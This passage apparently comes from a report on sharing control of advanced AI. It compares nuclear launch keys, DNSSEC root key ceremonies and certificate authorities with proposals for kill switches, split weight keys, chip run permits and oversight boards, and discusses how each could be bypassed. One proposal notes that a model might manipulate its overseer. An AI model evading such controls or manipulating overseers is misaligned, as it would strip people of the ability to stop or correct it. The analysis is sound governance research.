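The Chinese case is easy to reproduce by accident. If a governing AI had nine keyholders and one minister controlled four of the agencies that held keys, a 6-of-9 rule would need the agreement of only three people, the minister and two other keyholders. The rules would have to limit how many keys one person can control, as well as how many each person holds.

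### Holding the weapon without the code

From 1959 to 1963, Britain and the United States shared control of 60 American-made Thor missiles based in Britain. British crews operated the missiles, while American officers had custody of the warheads. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The two governments had agreed that any launch would be a joint decision.

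Each government therefore had a veto, but only over the 60 missiles. The United States had thousands of other nuclear weapons that it could use without a British key. Shared control of an AI has the same limit. If two countries each hold a key to one governing AI, and one of them has an equally capable model of its own, the other country gets very little protection from its key.

Thor also depended on good relations between the two countries, because the American officers worked on British bases and the British could presumably have overpowered them and taken their keys. It is easier to force the turn of a key than to get a code that only someone in Washington knows.

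Ukraine had the opposite problem when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. It was left with about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Under an agreement that December, Russia's president was to use the weapons only with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. But this was only a promise, because the launch system could work without Ukraine's consent.

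Without the codes, Ukraine could not have launched the missiles at short notice, so they did little to deter an attack. But its factories had built missiles for the Soviet Union, and some Western officials feared that it could replace the controls within a year or two. Ukraine could also refuse to let the warheads leave. Possession therefore gave it bargaining power, and in 1994 it agreed to send the warheads to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel, financial compensation and security assurances. Russia broke those assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014.

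A country that held only an encrypted copy of an AI's weights would be worse off than Ukraine was. Skilled engineers can reuse the nuclear material from a stolen or inherited warhead in a new weapon, but an encrypted file is useless unless someone breaks the encryption. A country that hosted the running AI would be in a much stronger position, because it could cut off the power or attack the chips holding the decrypted weights.

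### Why an AI is harder to lock

Nobody can copy a warhead, so a thief who steals one has only one bomb, and the owner can discover the theft by counting the rest. A thief who copies unencrypted weights leaves the original in place, so counting would not reveal the theft. The lock on a warhead is inside it and still works after a theft, but no lock protects a stolen copy of unencrypted weights.

Copying does help the defender in one way: if the keyholders have an encrypted backup, a server can erase its weights at the first sign of tampering without permanent loss. A warhead that disables itself is an expensive loss, so its designers have to worry about false alarms. The keyholders could make their servers far more sensitive to tampering than any warhead, provided that one false alarm could not wipe all the servers at once and stop pension payments.

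A warhead can also stay locked for its whole life. The United States has not used one in war since 1945, so its codes protect idle weapons. A governing AI runs all day on decrypted weights, so once the keyholders had approved the program and the machines, the weights would stay unlocked for weeks or months. During that time, security would depend on the protected processors and the people guarding them.

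The case for letting one person launch nuclear weapons depends on a deadline of about ten minutes. Decisions to retrain a model, copy its weights or change who holds the keys have no such deadline, so they can wait for six signatures. Emergency shutdown can have its own lower threshold. It is harder to require several signatures for military overrides, because a leader who wanted sole control of an army's AI could make the same argument about incoming missiles that has kept the nuclear decision in one person's hands since Truman.

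## What have the internet's root keys and certificate authorities shown?

The key at the top of the internet's address system is easier to study than nuclear locks. Nuclear codes are secret, so outsiders can only piece together how well the locks work, but the key's operators publish their rules, scripts and recordings. Since 2010, they have dealt with a jammed safe, a pandemic and two changes of key.

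The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A program called a resolver, often run by an internet provider, queries the root servers to find the .com servers, queries those to find example.com's own server, and gets the address from that server. The original system had no signatures, so an attacker who inserted a false answer could send a bank's customers to a copy of its website. An extension called DNSSEC adds a signature at each level, and resolvers that check the signatures reject forged answers.

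The chain of signatures starts with the root key. Resolvers around the world store its public half and use it to enforce the chain. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* explains that the private half signs only a short list of keys. The most important belongs to Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone, and signs all the zone's other records, including those that show who runs .com. Someone who stole the private half of the root key could approve their own key and forge answers for any name, although they would also have to intercept their victims' traffic.

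ICANN, a nonprofit that coordinates domain names, is responsible for the root key. Its affiliate PTI does the daily work under an older name, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

### A key ceremony, step by step

The private key is kept in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store a key and use it only when their access rules are met. According to RIPE (2020), a device destroys its contents if anybody tries to open it. The devices are at two guarded sites, one in El Segundo, California, and one in Culpeper, Virginia. About every three months, one of the sites hosts an IANA key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed and recorded event for creating or using a key.

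IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), which took effect that October, requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a device. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Each site has its own seven. An ordinary ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys for the next quarter.
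2. Staff take the device and a laptop out of the safes. The officers unlock their safe deposit boxes and take out their smart cards.
3. The laptop starts up from a DVD, which nobody can overwrite. The officers' cards go into the device one at a time and activate it.
4. The signing program shows the keys, the dates they cover and a hash of Verisign's file. It spells out the hash as a list of odd words, such as "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur".
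5. A Verisign employee, whose identity and job the staff have checked, reads the words aloud from Verisign's own copy. Everyone compares them with the screen.
6. The administrator tells the program to sign. Witnesses initial and time each step on the script.
7. Staff shut the device down, which deactivates the key, and return the signed file to Verisign, usually the next day.

The signatures work like the run permits described earlier. None may last longer than 21 days, so each ceremony produces nine overlapping sets to cover the quarter. If the ceremonies stopped, the signatures would expire, and resolvers that check them would stop finding websites. The officers can therefore withhold approval, but they are under a lot of pressure to sign because a lasting refusal would cut off a large part of the internet's users.

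### What each control adds

The device makes copying the key very difficult, but the key exists whole inside it. The 3-of-7 rule is therefore a condition that the device enforces, not a threshold signature.

The locked rooms and deposit boxes divide access between officers, who keep the keys to their boxes but can't enter the site alone, and staff, who can enter the site but normally have no box keys. The design's aims include reducing the risk of collusion and providing overlapping layers of protection in case one fails (IANA, 2020).

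The PIN adds almost no protection, because the policy requires every smart card to use the same one, 11223344, and the policy is public. This resembles the eight zeros on the Minuteman missiles, except that nobody here thinks the number is secret, and the protection comes from the locked box. A private PIN would stop staff who broke into a box from using the card, but if an officer forgot the PIN, the card would be as unusable as if it were lost.

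Reading out the hash shows that nobody has altered Verisign's file in transit. Unlike keyholders who approve a new AI model, the people in the room can also understand what they are approving, because the file contains only a few keys and dates.

Recordings and published logs let people who weren't there look for mistakes. Auditors check the records against the policy, and IANA (2026) reported the sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without an exception, for the period ending in November 2025. That is good evidence that IANA follows its rules, but much weaker evidence that the rules give power to the right people, because the auditors don't choose the rules.

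The second site mainly protects against loss. Each site keeps encrypted backups of the root key, and another seven outsiders hold shares of the key that decrypts them. Any five of these outsiders can recover the decryption key, but they can't reconstruct the root key with their shares alone because they don't have the backups. IANA makes them prove every year that they still have their shares. The higher threshold makes sense because nobody needs the backup in normal times. Losing three shares would make the decryption key unrecoverable, so the policy requires a plan once two are lost.

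### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key ceremony in California, a safe wouldn't open because its bolt didn't move, even with the right combination. *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (Davies, 2020) reports that drilling through the lock took about 20 hours over two days. IANA, which Davies ran, had never before needed the standby day that follows every ceremony. No number of willing keyholders could have fixed this. Counting only the keyholders who can block a system leaves out the locks, power supplies and software that can also block it.

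The pandemic was harder to deal with. IANA had picked officers from many countries to reduce the risk of collusion, and now most of them couldn't travel. In March, Davies circulated a plan under which IANA could bring in officers from around the world, use only those in the United States, or hold a ceremony with staff alone. The designers of the sites had allowed for the last option. Officers could send in their box keys, or staff could drill the boxes open.

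Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the cards without the officers "will shatter confidence" in the whole model. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that trust shouldn't depend on the officers alone, since anyone could watch, outside auditors checked the process, and IANA published the recordings, software and logs. In another message, a participant repeated the question of how anybody could prove that nothing bad happened after the cameras were off. Staff would still have a pile of keys, and if they put numbered seals on the locks, security would depend on stickers signed by the same people.

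IANA went ahead with the ceremony on 23 April. Four officers handed over their credentials to staff. The Register (2020) reported that they wrapped their box keys in opaque material and posted them in tamper-evident bags, which stayed closed until the ceremony so that each officer could check them by video. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, the keys went to different members of staff, ICANN's Board approved the plan, and only seven people were in the building. The ceremony produced enough signatures for nine months instead of three.

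This was a sensible response, and nobody has shown that anyone misused the key. But it also revealed that the outside officers can only watch and complain, because staff can open the boxes without them if they refuse to come. In theory, five officers can block a ceremony at one site and ten of the fourteen can block both, but even all fourteen couldn't stop ICANN if it were determined to go ahead. The large batch of signatures weakened their position further by delaying their next chance to object by six months.

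A governing AI also needs an emergency procedure, or a pandemic could leave it without repairs. But whoever can declare the emergency can bypass the keyholders. One remedy would be to let staff renew existing permissions during an emergency but not approve anything new. IANA's staff-only ceremony did roughly this, dropping all tasks that could wait, such as replacing officers and adding devices.

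### Two attempts at a new key

IANA generated a replacement for the root key in April 2023 but never used it. The company that made the devices storing the key was about to end support for them, and the key would have stayed in use longer than the devices. IANA switched to another company's devices, generated another key in April 2024, and now lists the 2023 key as "Abandoned" in *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

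The new devices also required a change to the rules. A US government standard grades such hardware from level 1 to level 4, and the old devices were certified at level 4. In March 2024 the policy was widened to accept devices certified at level 3 of a newer version of the standard, or devices still under review. The newer version may well make up for the lower level, but a supplier's business decision still led to a change in the rules that protect the key. The same could happen to an AI whose keyholders depend on one company's protected processors.

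Switching to the 2024 key took much longer than making it, because resolvers worldwide first needed its public half. IANA published the public half in the root zone on 11 January 2025. Under the automatic method, a resolver accepts a new key after the key has appeared there for 30 days with a valid signature from the old one. IANA waited until 11 October 2026 to switch.

Nobody knew for certain how many users the switch would disconnect. Wessels and Arends (2026), who work at Verisign and ICANN, found that over 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had the new one after about 500 days. *Rolling the root key* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports a test run through online advertisements, in which under 20% of the users whose resolvers check signatures appeared to have the new key in April 2026. APNIC thought this result improbable, since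 the test relied on an error message that has many other causes. Similar doubts about noisy data had delayed the first change of the root key, planned for 2017, by a year.

The switch went ahead on schedule, and the alarming measurement proved a poor predictor of the damage. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) relays ICANN's statement, made four days after the switch, that it was complete and that ICANN was looking into reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two of them. An administrator reported that email had got stuck on some older servers, and a router's built-in software contained only the old key.

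Old keys can also linger. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still kept the original 2010 key, which IANA had revoked in 2019. If a government replaced the keys to its AI, some servers would probably miss the update too. The government would have to find these servers and destroy the old private keys, because a thief with an old key could control any server that still accepted it.

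### What stays in ICANN's hands

The officers come from many countries but have little say in the rules. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the United States for only one of the fourteen, and countries such as Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and Iceland for the others.

| Power | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Activate the root key in a normal ceremony | 3 of 7 outside officers, with IANA staff |
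| Recover the backup key | 5 of 7 outside share holders |
| Hold an emergency ceremony without the officers | IANA staff (with ICANN Board approval in 2020) |
| Choose and dismiss officers | IANA |
| Change the policy or approve deviations from it | 6 of 8 committee members |
| Sign the contents of the root zone | Verisign |

Seven of the eight seats on the committee belong to PTI and six ICANN offices, such as the legal department. The committee chooses its own chair, who has the remaining vote. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Policy Management Authority Charter* (2025) requires 75% of the votes, or six, for a decision and further discussion if anyone votes no. Although six is twice the threshold for using the key, all six votes can come from people who answer to the same organisation. They could change the 3-of-7 rule without the consent of any outside officer, so an amendment rule needs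 independent voters as well as a high threshold.

IANA also decides who the officers are. Under its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, they are unpaid volunteers, and IANA may dismiss one who misses a whole year of ceremonies. It may also retire officers after five years, but it replaces at most one per ceremony for long service, which helps prevent anyone from quickly filling the group with allies.

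The US government had considered a design that spread control more widely. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from 2008, shows the root key divided into shares held by several organisations, a minimum number of which must cooperate to use it. Under this design, no single organisation could have replaced reluctant keyholders with its own staff. It would presumably have been slower and more expensive, and nobody knows how well it would have worked in 2020.

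Both sites are in the United States, so one government could seize every device or keep the officers out. George Michaelson, a serving officer, raised this problem in *A response to "Second IANA Naming Function Review Team (IFR2) Initial Report"* (2025). Michaelson worried that visa restrictions could prevent three officers from attending, and that IANA might then routinely fall back on the methods it used in the pandemic. The response proposed considering a site in a place like Geneva or Singapore. Davies had pointed out in 2020 that more sites would cost more, give attackers more targets and stand idle for longer.

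Another gap is that the officers approve Verisign's keys four times a year but don't see the records Verisign signs with them. If somebody inside Verisign signed a false record for .com, every signature would be valid. The threshold covers only the approval of keys, so their daily use depends on other controls. A governing AI could have the same gap if nine keyholders approved each new model while one contractor wrote its daily instructions.

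### On the web, any one authority is enough

DNSSEC helps a computer find the right address. When a browser then connects to a website, it checks a certificate, in which a certificate authority states that a particular public key belongs to that site. The authority typically asks the applicant to prove control of the site's name, for example by putting a file on the site, and then signs the certificate automatically. The browser accepts the certificate if the signature leads back to an authority on its built-in list.

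Certificate authorities protect their most important keys in much the same way as IANA. They negotiate rules with browser makers through the CA/Browser Forum, and these rules require at least two trusted people to back up or recover a key. When an authority creates a new root key, it must follow a script, and an auditor must witness the event or review a recording. Authorities normally keep root keys offline and use them to approve other keys, which sign the millions of ordinary certificates.

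The weakness is that a browser trusts dozens of authorities, and with few exceptions each can vouch for any website. If fifty authorities each require two people to use a key, an attacker needs only two people at whichever authority is easiest to corrupt. Adding authorities makes the system weaker, because each is another way in. This is the "any one of nine" arrangement from the first section, on a larger scale.

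Having many certificate authorities makes blocking very hard. If one refuses to serve a newspaper, the newspaper can go to another. The root key lacks this protection, because everyone depends on the same organisation. For a governing AI, the web's pattern might suit an emergency stop that any of several bodies could order, but it would be a very poor way to approve new instructions.

The rules now also set a threshold for checking that an applicant controls a site. An attacker who diverts internet traffic near an authority can appear to control someone else's site. Since 2025, authorities have had to repeat the check from several distant points on the network and refuse the certificate if too many of the results disagree. This makes an honest authority much harder to fool, but a dishonest one can skip the checks because it runs them itself.

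### DigiNotar

In the summer of 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. They made at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and didn't warn the public.

The fraud came to light in late August because an Iranian user's browser rejected a connection to Gmail. Google's browser, Chrome, had a built-in list of the authorities that Google's own sites used, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Most other websites had no such protection. The security firm Fox-IT, which investigated, counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had received the false Google certificate, almost all of them in Iran. Whoever was intercepting the traffic could have read those users' email.

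DigiNotar kept its signing keys in secure devices in a guarded room. But the intruders could use the company's network to reach the servers that controlled those devices, and at least some of the keys were apparently already active, so they could tell the system to sign without stealing a key or bribing anyone with a card. IANA activates its device only while the officers are present, which would have made this attack much harder. But an authority that issues certificates all day can't work that way, and neither could a governing AI.

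Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and it went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government had to rush to replace the certificates on its own websites. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed the Dutch release of the update that blocked DigiNotar. Removing a compromised keyholder can disrupt honest people who depend on it, so replacements should be ready beforehand.

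### Public logs

The main reform after DigiNotar was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that engineers at Google designed. An authority submits each certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a set time, usually a day. Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates to have timestamps from at least two logs with different operators. Apple introduced a similar requirement that year, and Firefox did so in 2025.

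To show that no entry has been deleted, a log hashes each certificate, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash is left. Changing any certificate would change that final hash. The log can prove that it includes a particular certificate by supplying one other hash for each round of pairing, which means three hashes for eight certificates and about thirty for a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

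If a forger at a corrupt authority leaves a certificate out of the logs, most browsers now reject it, and if they submit it, the website's owner can see it. To avoid both, they would need two log operators to issue timestamps promising to log the certificate and then not log it, so cheating in secret takes three organisations instead of one. Auditors who compare the logs might still catch them.

Logging does not stop a false certificate from working, though, and somebody has to check the logs to find it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used resolver run by the internet company Cloudflare. An attacker with one of these certificates and control of the network could have impersonated the resolver and seen which websites people were looking up. Fina said it had entered the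 wrong address while testing its systems, and that the private keys had never left its control. Cloudflare found no evidence that anybody had misused them.

The certificates were in the public logs, but the problem only became widely known in September 2025, when someone raised it on a mailing list. Cloudflare runs a log and sells a monitoring service, but it admitted that its alerts had missed them. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's Safari didn't trust Fina, but Microsoft did, so users of Windows and its Edge browser were exposed.

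A public log would be just as useful for a governing AI. Each server could reject any model or instruction that came without proof that its hash was in several independent logs. This would prevent six keyholders from secretly approving a special version for one ministry, which a threshold signature alone can't do. The Fina case suggests paying someone to read the log every day and giving them the right to have any new version tested.

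### Removing an authority

Browser makers can end an authority's business by taking it off their lists. In 2015, Google found in the logs that staff at Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had made test certificates for Google's sites without permission. A second investigation in 2017 concluded that Symantec had let partner companies issue certificates with too little supervision. Google said at least 30,000 certificates were affected, while Symantec said that only 127 had been issued wrongly and that they had done no harm.

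Symantec was too big to remove overnight, because a large share of the web's secure sites would have stopped working. Google finished phasing it out in October 2018, about a year and a half after it first proposed to act. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

Entrust lost browser makers' trust in 2024 because it had repeatedly broken the technical rules and been slow to put things right, not because of a break-in. In one incident, about 26,000 certificates lacked required information, and Entrust at first declined to cancel them. Google announced in June that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates with log timestamps after a cut-off date in November, and Mozilla and Apple set their own dates. Older certificates kept working until they expired, so websites had time to switch. Entrust sold its public certificate business in 2025.

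The timestamps make this gentler method possible. Without them, an authority could backdate a new certificate, as Mozilla caught the Chinese authority WoSign doing in 2016. Keyholders who had to remove a member could apply the same method to an AI's approvals, by honouring that member's old signatures and rejecting any that the logs first recorded after the removal.

### Do browser makers hold the real control?

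There is a good case that browser makers have more power than certificate authorities. The authorities hold the signing keys, but browser makers decide which authorities' keys to trust, which is a form of power to change the rules. In 2019 the CA/Browser Forum voted on limiting certificate lifetimes to about 13 months. The browser makers supported the limit, but most authorities opposed it and it failed. Apple then announced that its products would reject certificates with longer lifetimes if they were issued from September 2020 onwards, and the industry adopted the limit.

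Browser makers have even overruled a state. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a government certificate that would let it read their encrypted traffic. Google, Apple and Mozilla updated their browsers to reject it, including for people who had installed it. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it helps decide whether browsers accept its competitors' certificates.

Each browser maker can decide only for its own users, and a company whose browser broke thousands of popular sites would lose some of them to its rivals. This is partly why Symantec's removal took so long. Browser makers also do much of their work in public. Mozilla discusses complaints against certificate authorities in an open forum, where the authority can reply and anyone can examine the evidence.

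Governments can also limit browser makers' power to decide which certificate authorities to trust. A European Union law adopted in 2024 obliges browsers to recognise certain certificates from authorities that member states have approved. Browser makers and hundreds of security researchers objected that this could force browsers to keep accepting an authority their makers distrusted. The final text lets browser makers take precautions when they have substantiated concerns about a security breach.

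On balance, browser makers hold the strongest single power in the system, because they write the software that checks certificates. One of them could send out an update that accepted any certificate, and no authority's two-person rule would protect the people who installed it. Competition makes this less dangerous on the web, where somebody who distrusts Chrome can install Firefox in a few minutes. A country with one governing AI would probably have only one program that counted the keyholders' signatures, and its citizens couldn't switch to another.

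## Who has proposed multi-key control of advanced AI, and how would it work?

Most proposals for sharing control of advanced AI would give the keys or votes to states or international bodies. Their proponents worry that one government, most likely the American one, could use AI to dominate everyone else, or that nobody could stop an AI that had become dangerous. The proposals differ in which powers they split, and some rely on cryptography while others rely on law.

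### Nine founders and a two-thirds key

The most concrete plan comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes his ideal version of an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

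The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later and buy a stake. Two safeguards would protect the other founders if the United States tried to take over once AGI existed:

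- The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. "If technically feasible", decrypting them would take the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.
- The data centres would have kill switches, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to them.

MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, suggests splitting the key with Shamir's method. With a two-thirds threshold, any six of the nine founders could decrypt the weights and any four could prevent it. The Five Eyes countries would be one short, so the United States would need at least one of the chip-making countries even if all its intelligence partners agreed. Any six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without the United States.

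The kill switches have a very different threshold. Apparently, under the plan, any one of the nine leaders could use them to stop the AI. This might be a sensible rule for a dangerous experiment, but if the AI later paid pensions in all nine countries, New Zealand's prime minister alone could stop the payments.

The plan needs kill switches as well as a split key because the key protects only stored copies of the model, and half of the data centres that run it on decrypted weights would be in the United States. MacAskill doesn't say how the machines would keep their operators from getting the decrypted weights, so after an American takeover the other founders would depend mainly on the kill switches.

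MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept them. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement. If each founder owned the chips located in its territory, the other eight could together destroy half of the chips, but the United States would keep the rest, which might be plenty.

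### The votes and the missing clauses

The United States would also hold 52% of the votes. The other eight founders would share 15%, countries that obey the project's rules would get 10%, and new members could buy the remaining 23%. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or changing its fundamental instructions, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders.

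With 52% of the votes, the United States could veto the release of the weights, but six other founders would together have enough key shares to decrypt them anyway. The veto would work only as long as those six respected the treaty or had no copy of the encrypted file.

An appendix turns the plan into a draft treaty that omits both safeguards. The draft repeats the 52% and puts half of the computing power on American territory, but it has no clause about encrypting weights, splitting keys or installing kill switches. It also drops the requirement for six founders to consent, so two-thirds of the votes would be enough for any major decision, including amending the treaty.

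The draft doesn't say whether the vote total for amending the treaty includes unsold shares or company-owned shares, which can't vote. If it does, all nine founders together have 67% of the votes, barely more than the required two-thirds, so the United States would need a lot of support. If it leaves these shares out, the United States would start with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could amend the treaty alone.

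This looks like an oversight. MacAskill describes the plan as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. Restoring the six-founder rule would fix the problem, because the United States would then need five other founders however the votes were counted. The keys and kill switches would still need their own clauses. Otherwise, the majority that runs the project day to day could decide not to build them.

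### Three signatures a week

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, would split only the power to keep AI chips running. In *d/acc* (2025), he prefers making people legally liable for the harm their AI does, but says he would support this scheme if he became convinced that liability was too weak. Every industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let it run only if it received three signatures a week. The signatures would come from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.

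This is a 3-of-3 threshold on a run permit. Any one body could stop the chips within a week by declining to sign, and the other two could not overrule it. Buterin wants a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare if AI came close to causing a catastrophe. One body could sustain such a pause by refusing 52 to 104 weekly signatures in a row, and ending it would take all three. That suits an emergency measure, but it also means that a single body could demand concessions from the world's AI industry in exchange for its signature.

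The same signatures would work on every chip, so the three bodies could not keep some machines running and stop others. Buterin likes this because governments usually exempt their armed forces from safety laws, and this design would make an exemption technically difficult. It would also prevent anyone from using the permits to punish a single country. The drawback is that the three bodies could not shut down one dangerous system on its own. If a plotter captured one country's governing AI, the signatories would have to leave it on or switch off every other country's AI along with it.

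All the chips would also stop if one body lost its key or was abolished, and Buterin describes no replacement procedure. A 3-of-4 rule would keep the chips running after one such loss, but stopping them would then take two bodies.

Signatures also wouldn't protect the model itself, because the three bodies would approve running chips in general, and somebody could change a governing AI's weights or instructions without asking them. Buterin admits the scheme has holes and is only a stopgap. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later, and he deliberately exempts consumer machines.

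### Who may rewrite the rules on a chip?

Hardware-enabled guarantees would use a second processor beside each AI chip to count signatures. Their rules could be changed, unlike the one fixed rule that Buterin's chips would enforce. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* leaves open who would control these rules, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. It suggests that chips could require several states to approve certain steps, such as large training runs.

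*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* works out how states might share this power. Manufacturers would install the public keys of a few approvers, which would be major states or groups of states. Suppose that the approvers are the United States, the European Union and China. The suggested rules would then work like this:

1. All three must sign any new set of rules.
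2. Each set expires after a fixed period, perhaps three months, and a chip with expired rules locks down.
3. If the three can't agree on new rules, any two can extend the current ones.

Requiring all three approvers to agree stops two of them from writing rules that cripple the third's chips. It also makes safety rules harder to pass, since the approver most willing to take risks can veto any new limit. Adding approvers strengthens both effects and slows each change. Small states could share one approver's seat, which would give them a say without lengthening the list of approvers.

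The threshold for extensions is harder to set. If one signature were enough, an approver could agree to a strict new rule in public, secretly extend the old one, and keep using it in some of its own data centres. If two were needed, two approvers could threaten to let the third's chips lock down unless it made concessions. A possible remedy is to keep each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting versions. One signature could then safely be enough for an extension, but nobody has worked out the details.

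A worse danger is that a state might secretly find a way around the rules on its own chips and then refuse to sign any changes. The unanimity requirement, which was meant to protect its rivals, would then keep them bound by rules it could ignore. *International Security Applications* says this possibility alone could make the arrangement unacceptable to important states. It considers an agreement in which chips only report what they are doing, and don't enforce anything, probably more stable, because the other states could drop the limits as soon as they detected cheating.

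The main alternative is to require k of n votes for a change, with states, and perhaps some large companies, holding different numbers of votes. A cheating state could then no longer veto the others' decisions, but the others could also combine against an innocent state, for example to make it share its technology. To block a change alone, a state would need n − k + 1 votes (*International Security Applications* gives n − k, which is one too few). Major powers would presumably demand at least that many, which would restore the veto.

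The most original suggestion is to have two rival blocs each design and build a processor that counts the signatures, both to the same specification. The chip would lock down whenever the processors' outputs differed, so a hidden flaw in one would be useless unless the other bloc had built in the same flaw. This would protect the count from any single manufacturer, but might double the security hardware's cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's. The blocs would still need to trust the sealed case around both processors, and might have to put one bloc's case inside the other's.

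Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the processors into all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop mattering for frontier AI. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the new chips would take over between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing chips or updating their built-in software would be faster but less secure. Buterin's scheme would face a similar delay.

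### A board instead of a key

Control can be split without cryptography. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what the US government should do if it took direct control of AGI development, without arguing that it should take control. The paper recommends a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions would be binding under an Act of Congress.

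At several checkpoints, the project's engineers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe to continue. These checkpoints would come before the main training run, after it, before staff used the model, and before the model got access to new systems or data. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new test.

She doesn't specify the board's size, but one of the bodies she models it on, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. On a five-member board with that party limit, three members of one party could approve a checkpoint by simple majority. A two-thirds rule would require four votes, so they would need support from outside their party, and any two members could block approval.

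Stopping would be much easier. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, much as workers at a Toyota factory can stop the production line by pulling a cord. That person might then have an hour to justify the halt in a report to the project's internal compliance and risk monitoring teams, and more senior people would have to approve longer pauses. The president could also order a halt, but only the board could decide to resume.

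All these orders would go through one designated person, who would have to avoid talking to the model in case it manipulated them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks, which rules out a remote off-switch. This is a problem for MacAskill's kill switches too, because a switch that works from Berlin or Tokyo needs a connection that attackers could also use. Without a connection, each founder would have to station its own people at the data centres, where American guards could stop them from reaching the switch.

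The board's power would depend on people obeying the law. If a president told the engineers to continue after a vote had failed, no technical control would stop them from running the training program. Courts and Congress might step in, but perhaps not before training finished. The board would also judge only technical safety. The government would still make the strategic decisions about how to use the AI, so the board could approve a reliable model that a president then used against opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse says the risk of concentrated power deserves serious attention but is outside her report's scope.

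*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a more recent treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would halt dangerous AI development mainly by controlling chips. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, could amend the agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), who published the full version in July, think the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but say the political will doesn't exist.

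### What exists so far

Nobody has reported building any of these designs in full or testing one on a frontier model. The table shows which power each design would split and what would enforce that split.

| Design | Power | Needed to use it | Needed to block it | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's split key | Decrypting the weights | 6 of 9 founders | 4 founders | Encryption |
| MacAskill's kill switches | Stopping the data centres | 1 founder | All 9 founders | Switches of an unspecified kind |
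| Buterin's permits | Keeping industrial AI chips running | 3 of 3 bodies | 1 body | The chips |
| Hardware guarantees, with three approvers | Changing the rules on chips | 3 of 3 approvers | 1 approver | The chips |
| The same | Extending the current rules | 2 of 3 approvers | 2 approvers | The chips |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board, with five members and a two-thirds rule | Passing a checkpoint | 4 of 5 members | 2 members | US law |

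Designs for hardware guarantees are the most developed, but in April 2025 the researchers behind them were still recommending research on the basic components. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside, but it does not count signatures or enforce the result. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats approval by several parties as a possible later addition to its design.

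Some parts of these proposals have already been used elsewhere. Shamir's method is decades old, protected processors already run commercial models, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding decisions about reactors. The voting rules in MacAskill's plan have the closest precedent, as they resemble those Intelsat used from 1964.

### Deadlock, delay and leaks

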